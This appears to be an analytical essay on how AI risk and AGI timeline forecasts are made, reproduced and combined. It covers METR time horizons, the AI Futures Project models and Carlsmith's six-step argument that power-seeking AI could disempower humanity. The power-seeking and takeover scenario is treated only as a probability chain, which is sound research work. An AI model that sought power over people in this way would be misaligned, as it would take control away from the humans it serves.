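The organisers chose people because they disagreed. The sceptics had just been through a tournament full of arguments about AI risk without being persuaded, so they were probably harder to persuade than an average superforecaster. However, people chosen for extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones the next time, even if nobody talks to them. No comparison group answered again after eight weeks without debating, so the small convergence might have happened anyway. With 11 people in each group, many of the differences between cruxes could also be due to chance.

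The participants' conditional forecasts were also unstable. The organisers asked twice what would follow if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned participants' median forecast of a later catastrophe was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour on a fuller version of the question. The second figure was lower than the group's forecast with no such events. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants also misjudged what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts that spring because of the political response.

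Adversarial collaborations on other subjects suggest that it is uncommon, but not rare, for participants to say they changed their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave complicated answers. Those scholars usually had new experiments to discuss, whereas the AI forecasters mostly had each other's reasoning.

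A later study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed a general audience that came to Harvard University to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. This can't be compared directly with the concerned forecasters' 20%, because the question assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded and the attendees were not a random sample.

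### The conditions for agreement

The participants in the 2023 project could discuss each other's forecasts for weeks, so they came fairly close to the common knowledge that Aumann's theorem requires. The theorem also requires a common prior. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* singles out identical priors as the especially problematic assumption in practical disputes, and the crux scores support that. If you share a prior with someone and think they reason well, a change in their opinion is evidence for you. The median sceptic would raise their forecast to 1% if superforecasters as a group became much more worried, but would not change it if leading alignment researchers changed their minds. "They seem to think very differently to me," one sceptic explained. This could reflect different priors or distrust of the researchers' reasoning, and the experiment's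 results don't show which.

The participants didn't share all their evidence either. One concerned participant believed that combining existing methods could lead to superintelligent AI, but declined to explain how in "a relatively public setting", so sceptics couldn't evaluate the argument.

Eight weeks of discussion also falls short of the long stream of shared evidence that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires. The answers to the cruxes will provide a little shared evidence by 2030, and the groups' forecasts for some of them are far apart. For example, the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that by then the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, and the median sceptic gave 10%. One group's forecast will turn out to be much more accurate than the other's on that question, but neither median participant said that the answer would change their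 probability of catastrophe.

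## Timeline and takeoff models run on the same data

The forecasters in the 2023 project argued mostly in words, which made it hard to find the exact step where they disagreed. Models of when AGI will arrive, and of how fast AI will improve afterwards, express each step as an equation. Anyone who runs a published model with its published inputs will get the same date, apart from random variation in its simulations. The harder test is whether a second person gets a similar date after independently choosing the inputs or analysing the same data.

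### METR's time horizon

Several recent models start from measurements by METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the measure's creators warns that it refers to an amount of human labour, not how long an AI can work alone. He also thinks many people overstate its precision.

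METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the calculation. METR has about 230 tasks, which would take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. It usually gives each AI system eight attempts at a task and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then assumes that, if a task takes a person time *t*, the system's chance of passing is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ).

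Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the system passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. METR chooses the *h* and *k* that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

A system's horizon comes from a single curve fitted to tasks of every length, so its results on easy tasks affect the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of 12 hours in March 2026. If it had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have been nine hours, even though it would have been a better model. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve falls more steeply and reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

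METR corrected a mistake in the same month. Its software had been penalising steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried several other changes that an analyst could reasonably make:

| Change in the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
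| Fit a different kind of curve | up to 35% lower |
| Leave out tasks that anyone can look up | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower |

The effects overlap, so one can't simply add them up. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these effects, since a different set could often halve or double the result. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR estimated the lengths of the rest.

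These errors can have little effect on a forecast. For example, if horizons double every four months and every true horizon is 40% shorter than METR reports, AI would reach each horizon only about three months later than the reported trend implies. Errors that grow as AI improves affect forecasts more, because they also make progress look faster than it was. The mistake of March 2026 had this effect because it lowered the reported horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones.

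### One dataset, three doubling times

The forecast depends much more on how quickly horizons double, and METR's estimate of the doubling time varies with the year in which the trend starts. The last column below shows how long it would take for horizons to grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year. That is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | From 16 to 2,000 hours |
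|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years |

Considerable uncertainty remains even with a fixed starting year. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives 2.0 to 3.1 years.

The set of tasks also affects the trend. When METR expanded it from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The trend became steeper because the estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. METR believes the new set is better but says it probably reflects a slightly different trend. METR did not retest the oldest models, so the 196-day figure combines results from both sets.

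A later starting year uses more relevant evidence but less of it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and counts only 14 METR tasks in that range. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that the trend is visible over several years, but argues that noise hides it over shorter periods. For instance, METR's intervals for GPT-4 and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, overlap substantially, although the later model was obviously more capable.

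To choose between the starting years, a forecaster needs to know why progress sped up. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), suspects that companies caused it by starting to spend much more on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep increasing that spending at the same pace, so he would expect growth to fall back towards its long-run rate. But he also considers it plausible, though unlikely, that the speed-up is the start of much faster growth, which would fit the same points on METR's chart.

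An outside analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested this more formally. It fitted four curves to METR's results: one with steady exponential growth, two that accelerate and one that levels off. All four had a Brier score of 0.067 and were about equally good at predicting results left out of the fit. Yet their forecasts differ greatly, and the curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month. METR replied that three of the curves looked unlikely to fit the data back to 2019. The analyst added the older data and found that the curves still fitted about equally well.

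The same exchange showed that two analysts can mean different things by a horizon. An 80% horizon is the length of task at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, but the task can be one of average difficulty for its length or one picked at random from tasks of that length. The two definitions give different answers because some short tasks are very hard for AI, which lowers the average success rate. For one recent system, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the outside analysis gave about 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second, while METR's own method gave 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built another model, also based on random tasks, and its 80% horizons for the best systems were about twice METR's.

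### From a horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, uses METR's trend to forecast what it calls an Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The group's model relates METR's horizons to effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with how efficiently the software uses that power. It extends this relationship to estimate the effective compute at which the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. It then simulates how soon a company could reach that level, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI that speeds up research.

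In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model, data and definition of an Automated Coder, but Kokotajlo's median date for one was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Kokotajlo thought horizons were doubling every 4 months, and Lifland thought every 4.5. Kokotajlo also required an 80% horizon of one working year, which he had just lowered from three because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Lifland's requirement in December had been about 125 to 130 years, and the April update mentions no change to it.

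By a rough calculation, the required horizon separates Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts by about six times as much as the doubling time does. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour. Reaching 2,000 hours, or one work year, takes 11 doublings, which is 44 months at Kokotajlo's rate and 49 at Lifland's, a difference of five months. Going from one year to 125 takes another seven doublings, which adds 31 months at Lifland's rate. The gap is smaller in the full model, because both men expect doublings to become faster, and their other inputs differ too.

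METR has no task longer than 30 hours, so its data can't show whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year or 125 years. It also isn't clear what a horizon that long means. Someone who works on a project for three years gets feedback from a manager along the way, and one commenter on the December model asked whether the AI would too. That commenter thought three years was already far more than coding would need. Another replied that a very long requirement might make sense as an allowance for the unwritten knowledge people pick up on the job.

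The forecast also depends on the shape of the trend. The authors argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so its horizon must at some point become infinite. A steady exponential never does, so they prefer a curve whose doublings get faster. With a steady exponential and his other inputs unchanged, Kokotajlo's December model would have given 2034 instead of 2029, or 2030 if he had also assumed a four-month doubling time.

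Both men then adjusted the model's output using their own judgement. In December, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo added a year to his after weighing considerations that included private information. Someone who reruns the code can reproduce the output but not these adjustments.

The two-year gap is small compared with the uncertainty each man reports. Lifland's December forecast gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow such a range, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the range could widen if the date began to look later.

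### Errors, reruns and replies

The group published an earlier model in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. With its inputs set to their medians, that model predicted that a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone, would arrive in January 2027. The December 2025 model predicted it would arrive in December 2031.

About two of the five extra years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The earlier model's builders had assumed, without noticing, that software doesn't become harder to improve as it gets better. The model also had a bug in its estimate of the speed-up from partly automated research. The other three or so years came from new input values, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and adding computing power for experiments to the model. The builders say these improvements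 to the model changed their views more than the new evidence about AI did.

Outsiders can rerun the new model on a website. One reader changed a setting for how quickly horizon doublings speed up, and takeoff lengthened from 2.7 years to more than four, even though the setting was supposed to affect only the period before takeoff. One of the model's builders repeated the run and got four years and two months. The builder then used a different setting to delay the Automated Coder by a similar amount, and takeoff took just as long. Takeoff probably lengthened because computing power grows more slowly at later dates, though the builder added that a second effect might contribute.

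The run was therefore easy to reproduce but harder to understand. The same reader had complained that the equations weren't all in one place, and felt able to summarise the model only after about an hour with two of its authors. Sarma and colleagues note in their RAND report that there has been no systematic independent replication of two older, influential models, Ajeya Cotra's estimate of AGI timelines from the computing power of the brain and Davidson's model of takeoff.

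Forecasters don't always reproduce their own numbers either. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After checking his figures more carefully, he decided he was close to Lifland on the Automated Coder, and said his views weren't very stable when he reflected on them.

### Whether takeoff feeds on itself

Takeoff depends on two opposing effects. Better AI is better at AI research, which speeds up the next improvement. But the easiest ideas run out, so each further improvement takes more research.

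In the AI Futures model, *S* is software efficiency, meaning how much a company gets out of each unit of computing power, and *R* is research effort. The proportional growth rate of *S* is

*R* × *S*⁻ᵝ,

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software also raises *R*. If *R* is proportional to *S*ᵐ, the growth rate is proportional to

*S*ᵐ⁻ᵝ.

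If *m* is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If *m* is smaller, growth fades unless the company adds computing power. The ratio *m*/β is one way to express the returns to research effort, and the threshold is 1.

One can also ask how long the AI's research ability takes to double. Each doubling takes

2^(β/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before. In the median case of the December model with Lifland's inputs, β is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long. In the *AI 2027* model, each took about 0.7 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take 89 months at a ratio of 1.2 and 33 months at 0.7.

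The December model and its inputs allow either outcome. In 38% of its simulations the doublings became faster, and in 17% they did so at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. Some inputs are extremely uncertain. For example, the authors' 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2 to 201 times. Their estimate of how much better the best researchers are than good ones at choosing experiments is based partly on a survey with 12 responses, which they advise readers to treat with great caution.

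Progress can continue even when the value is below the threshold, because the simulations also include growth in computing power. The median simulation took five years to go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median was two years and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing. Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff within three years from the model's 43% to 60%.

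Fairly small revisions can change the estimate of whether progress feeds on itself. A 27% rise in *m* would cross the threshold. In August 2026, Lifland raised two inputs that determine *m*, partly because of a forthcoming study of how well AI chooses experiments. On their own, these changes would have raised *m* by about 16% from its December value and reduced the ratio between successive doublings from 1.2 to about 1.07. The group also began to allow for the time needed to retrain a model after each discovery, which made the modeled takeoff slower.

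Other researchers approach the threshold differently. Davidson and co-author Houlden rely mainly on how quickly AI systems have come to need less computing power for the same performance, while AI Futures researchers prefer to estimate how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments. Kokotajlo wrote in December that, for now, disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about the value of any input. He also trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

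### When several methods agree

By August the group had two more ways to estimate what an Automated Coder requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and another based on the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that these methods and the time horizon method "gave basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the dates, and the agreement made him more confident.

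It should make other people only slightly more confident. All three methods feed into the same model, with the same projections of computing power, and one person chose all their inputs. The authors acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards inputs that would confirm their views, though they mostly avoided looking at results while choosing. Lifland had seen results from a simplified version of the programming method before he chose his final inputs for it.

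Another forecaster using that simplified version could easily have got a different date. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. If the current factor were 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as roughly a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. If it were 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the date would be September 2027.

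Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. For example, Metaculus's combined forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Davidson's takeoff model gave 2040 with his original inputs and gives about 2030 with recent data.

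But the methods share much of their evidence. Forecasters on prediction platforms often move their dates after a company releases an important model, and the researchers who answer surveys see the same releases. Dates from the computing-power models moved because companies had used more computing power, and improved their software faster, than the modellers had assumed, and those same trends produced the new releases. As further support, Sarma and colleagues cite an "independent" European assessment, also published by RAND, that in their words reviewed the same evidence.

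The methods also influence each other. The AI Futures Project's April update gave a little weight to predictions by researchers at AI companies. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies' forecasts and investments can reinforce each other without providing independent confirmation.

The shift to earlier dates may still be justified. If AI has improved faster than people expected, every sensible method should now give an earlier date. But those dates then all reflect the same evidence. By the formula from the first section, three methods whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.15 independent ones. Methods can also all shift earlier and still give very different dates. Metaculus's 2033 is well before the 2047 from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, though part of that gap probably comes from Metaculus's easier definition.

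Sarma and colleagues also find that substantial disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same, even between people with similar training in the same organisation. Their report reviews existing work and doesn't include an experiment, so it can't establish how much. Kokotajlo and Lifland are a useful case because they share an employer, a milestone, a dataset and a model, yet their April medians were two years apart. They also influence each other, so two people working separately might have differed by more. In August, for example, Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for the speed-up in programming partly because Lifland and another researcher thought it was longer.

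## Risk estimates built from a chain of steps

Timeline models split the path to AGI into steps that people can argue about separately. Forecasters can treat catastrophe in the same way. They list the things that would have to happen, estimate the probability of each one given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

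This formula is always true. If two people use the same list of steps and get different totals, they can compare their estimates for each step to see which ones account for the difference.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the best-known estimate of this kind while working at Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. By 2070, in his argument:

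1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
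6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

The probability of catastrophe is then

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5%.

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on what he had been thinking about. He got about 1% when he entered low figures at every step and about 40% when he entered high ones. In May 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the six steps, so readers can't tell which ones changed.

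### The same steps in other hands

Open Philanthropy invited reviewers to assess the argument and give their own probabilities. Twelve reviewers' overall estimates are public, and they range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The median is about 3%, not far from 5%, but four of the twelve were below 1% and three were at 30% or more. Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose dates for an Automated Coder were only two years apart, gave 65% and 30%.

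Modest differences at individual steps can multiply into a large difference in the total. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for the second, third and fourth steps, but 25% instead of 65% for the first, 20% instead of 40% for the fifth and 50% instead of 95% for the last. No figure differed by more than a factor of 2.6, yet his total was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's.

Two reviewers can also reach the same total while disagreeing sharply about individual steps, and someone who saw only the totals would count this as a successful replication. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%, but Wallace gave the first step 10% and the fourth 95%, while the engineer gave the first 90% and the fourth 10%.

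With funding from Open Philanthropy, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, then presented the argument to 21 superforecasters. They first answered alone, then debated on a shared platform where other superforecasters could join in, and gave final answers in May 2023.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, median | Reviewers, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible | 65% | 80% | 10% to over 99% |
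| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% to 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 80% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 10% to 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% or less to 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% to 98% |
| Total | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% to over 77% |

The reviewers' column leaves out most of the figures from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who used three steps of his own. It also leaves out one answer to the last step from someone who may have misread it. The widest disagreements, measured as ratios, are on the third and fifth steps.

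The superforecasters and Carlsmith roughly agreed about the chance that power-seeking AI would do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Multiplying the first four steps gives 10% with the superforecasters' medians and 14% with Carlsmith's figures. Almost all of their disagreement was about what would happen after that. Carlsmith's figures for the last two steps multiply to 38%, while the superforecasters' medians multiply to 2%. Carlsmith regards the last step as largely a question of ethics, since it depends on how good or bad a future run by such systems would be, and skill at forecasting may not help much with that. But the fifth step is a forecast, and their estimates for it differed by a factor of eight.

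The comparison has several weaknesses. The superforecasters answered two years after the original estimate, when GPT-4 had already come out. *Alignment report reviewer questions* also asked for rough probabilities on "imprecisely operationalized claims", so people could give different answers because they had different events in mind. One superforecaster gave two forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. The medians for the six steps multiply to only 0.2%, a fifth of the median total. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the product of the medians need not equal the median of each forecaster's product, but the superforecasters' column should not be read as one person's chain of reasoning.

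The exercise located the disagreement, which comparing 5% with 1% alone could not have done, but it did little to reduce it. The original author was hardly persuaded by the superforecasters' written arguments. He lowered his estimate only somewhat and was unsure how far to defer to them on such long-range questions.

### What can go wrong when people multiply

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "multiple stage fallacy" is a set of errors that includes treating steps as more independent than they are, which people may do because they fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI. Three things must go wrong for a catastrophe, and each has a 10% chance in a careful world and a 90% chance in a careless one. Taken alone, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But once the first thing has gone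 wrong, the world is probably careless, so the second has an 82% chance. If that goes wrong too, the third has an 89% chance. The correct probability of a catastrophe is therefore 36.5%, almost three times as high.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) considers a model in which a catastrophe has to get past several layers of protection. He argues that even someone with no opinion about any of the layers should assign a higher probability of doom than the model first suggests, because of how the layers depend on each other.

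The number of steps can also affect the estimate. If a forecaster is reluctant to go above 90% for anything, an argument with six near-certain steps gets 53%, and one with twelve gets 28%. Splitting the same argument into more steps can therefore lower the total. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument in three steps (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he had grown used to thinking in six steps.

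In a separate survey for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for a 2022 essay contest, Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe if somebody builds AGI. They estimated this directly and also gave probabilities for six steps adapted from the original argument. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while the average answers to the steps multiplied to 18.7%. Among the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the question into steps seems to have lowered the answer, but the difference was much smaller than the disagreement among the reviewers.

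The list of steps may also leave out routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts that this makes his estimate a lower bound. Somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy them by accident, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, well below his total of 65%, so he either saw a good deal of risk outside the chain or distrusted the multiplication.

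Soares objected to the direction of the argument because he thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. This is the "default-failure" habit of thought from the 2023 debates, and listing the steps to catastrophe doesn't settle whether that view is correct.

One argument for multiplying the probabilities of each step is that some outcomes require many things to happen, which a forecaster who estimates the overall probability directly can overlook. Carlsmith points out that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. That seems right, but it supports using both methods and investigating any gap between them, rather than trusting the product.

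### Combining the forecasters

Even when all the forecasts are in, somebody has to choose a rule for combining them. The two groups in the 2023 debates ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%, and three common rules give very different results:

| Rule | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, (*p* + *q*)/2 | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean, √(*pq*) | 1.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |

The plain geometric mean is technically flawed because it gives a 1.5% chance of catastrophe and an 89.4% chance of no catastrophe, which don't add up to 100%. Rescaling them to add up to 100% gives a 1.7% chance of catastrophe, the same result as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The serious choice is therefore between 10.1% and 1.7%.

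One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it is consistent with Bayes' rule. If both groups see evidence that favours catastrophe by 10 to 1, the result is the same whether they update before or after combining their estimates. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 36% and combining first gives 53%. Supporters also cite two large comparisons on past forecasting questions in which averaging odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, though such questions rarely involve probabilities as small as 0.12%.

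The case for the arithmetic mean is strongest when one forecaster is right and you don't know which. Suppose one surveyor gives a house a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it one in ten trillion. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of collapse is 25%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in three million, which would imply that the house is safe to sleep in. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for less extreme cases, such as two experts who say 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is then 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

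Whether to average odds or probabilities depends on why the forecasters disagree. If each has part of the evidence and has weighed it sensibly, averaging odds is reasonable. If they hold rival theories and only one can be correct, averaging probabilities is better. The sceptics and the concerned group look more like forecasters with rival theories, but nobody has shown that either group's theory is correct, and a third theory might be.

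### "Dissolving" the risk

Bates got a much lower figure than 18.7% from the same survey. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of odds across the results was 1.6%, and about half of the results were below 3%. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method to argue that we shouldn't be surprised to see no aliens.

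A small example shows why so many of the results are low. Suppose there are two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 3% or 33%. The four possible products are 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.89%. Three of the four are below 1% because one low probability is enough to make the product low. The geometric mean of the products is about 1%, but their arithmetic mean is 3.24%, which equals the product of the two steps' averages (18% × 18%). Uncertainty about the steps makes most of the products low without lowering their average.

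Readers objected that 1.6% isn't the probability of catastrophe. The arithmetic mean of the simulations was 9.65%. The risk was 50% or more in about 5% of them, and those alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%. Bates replied that the average mattered less than the spread, since a funder might want one plan for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk one. The spread does matter for planning, but a bettor who took 1.6% as the odds would expect to lose money if the simulations were right.

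Mixing people's answers at random also ignores how each person's answers are related. People who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, and their later answers may depend on their reasons for the earlier ones. Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's chains multiply to 44% and 0.5%, which average 22%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 8%. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated, and had found no other published chain to test it on.

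### How other fields make expert judgement repeatable

Engineers and geologists also estimate the risk of events with few precedents. Many use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes structured methods of this kind as standard in high-stakes fields such as nuclear regulation.

The mathematician Roger Cooke added a way to decide how much weight each expert's estimates should get. Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a low, middle and high value, choosing the low and high so that they think the truth has a 90% chance of falling between them. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the truth about 18 times. An expert whose ranges contain it only nine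 times gets little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges get more. Scientists have used the method to advise on the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Anyone who has the answers can recalculate the weights, so the organisers' opinion of the experts doesn't affect the result, but their choice of test questions can.

Cooke's method needs test questions that resemble the question being forecast. A volcanologist's estimates for past eruptions are good evidence of how well they judge the next one. For the risk of losing control of AI, the available test questions are about things like benchmark scores or investment, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about track records on other questions applies.

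Recent studies of AI risk have borrowed other parts of these procedures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated vulnerability and responsibility on five-point scales. The researchers counted a consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. This is a strict standard for ratings, but two experts who both choose "highly vulnerable" may have very different probabilities in mind. The experts also saw each other's ratings before the second round, so agreement in that round isn't independent.

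Others don't aim for consensus. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version of Delphi in which experts discuss their disagreements but needn't change their estimates. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task that an imaginary AI system could solve on a standard test. They then estimated the probability that a criminal group with access to the system would successfully develop and deploy malware. Tying a step to a named task removes much of the vagueness that troubled the reviewers of the six-step argument.

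Building these estimates also takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses with ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and reasons, and then go through a second round, which took weeks or months. Because these chains describe crimes that already happen, investigators can eventually compare at least some of the steps with real attacks.

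## What forecasts that have come due can show

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute both ran and graded the tournament, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Four of the questions were about how good AI would become. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

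| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The outcomes weren't independent, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected and this raised all four results. If we count that as a single surprise, the odds in the experts' favour are only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that figure would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

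Experts haven't always been more accurate than forecasters. The machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in 2021 in which professional superforecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Forecasters underestimated progress again in his follow-up for 2023, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the experts were even further off.

### Equal accuracy and simple rules

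Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck.

The climate questions help to explain why the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but only matched them overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The median expert expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate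 on AI and less accurate on climate. These results don't clearly show that either group reads evidence better in general.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two rules that need no expertise, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Their median did no better than the trend rule, and there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), political experts in Tetlock's earlier research also had trouble beating extrapolation from base rates on leadership turnover and economic indicators.

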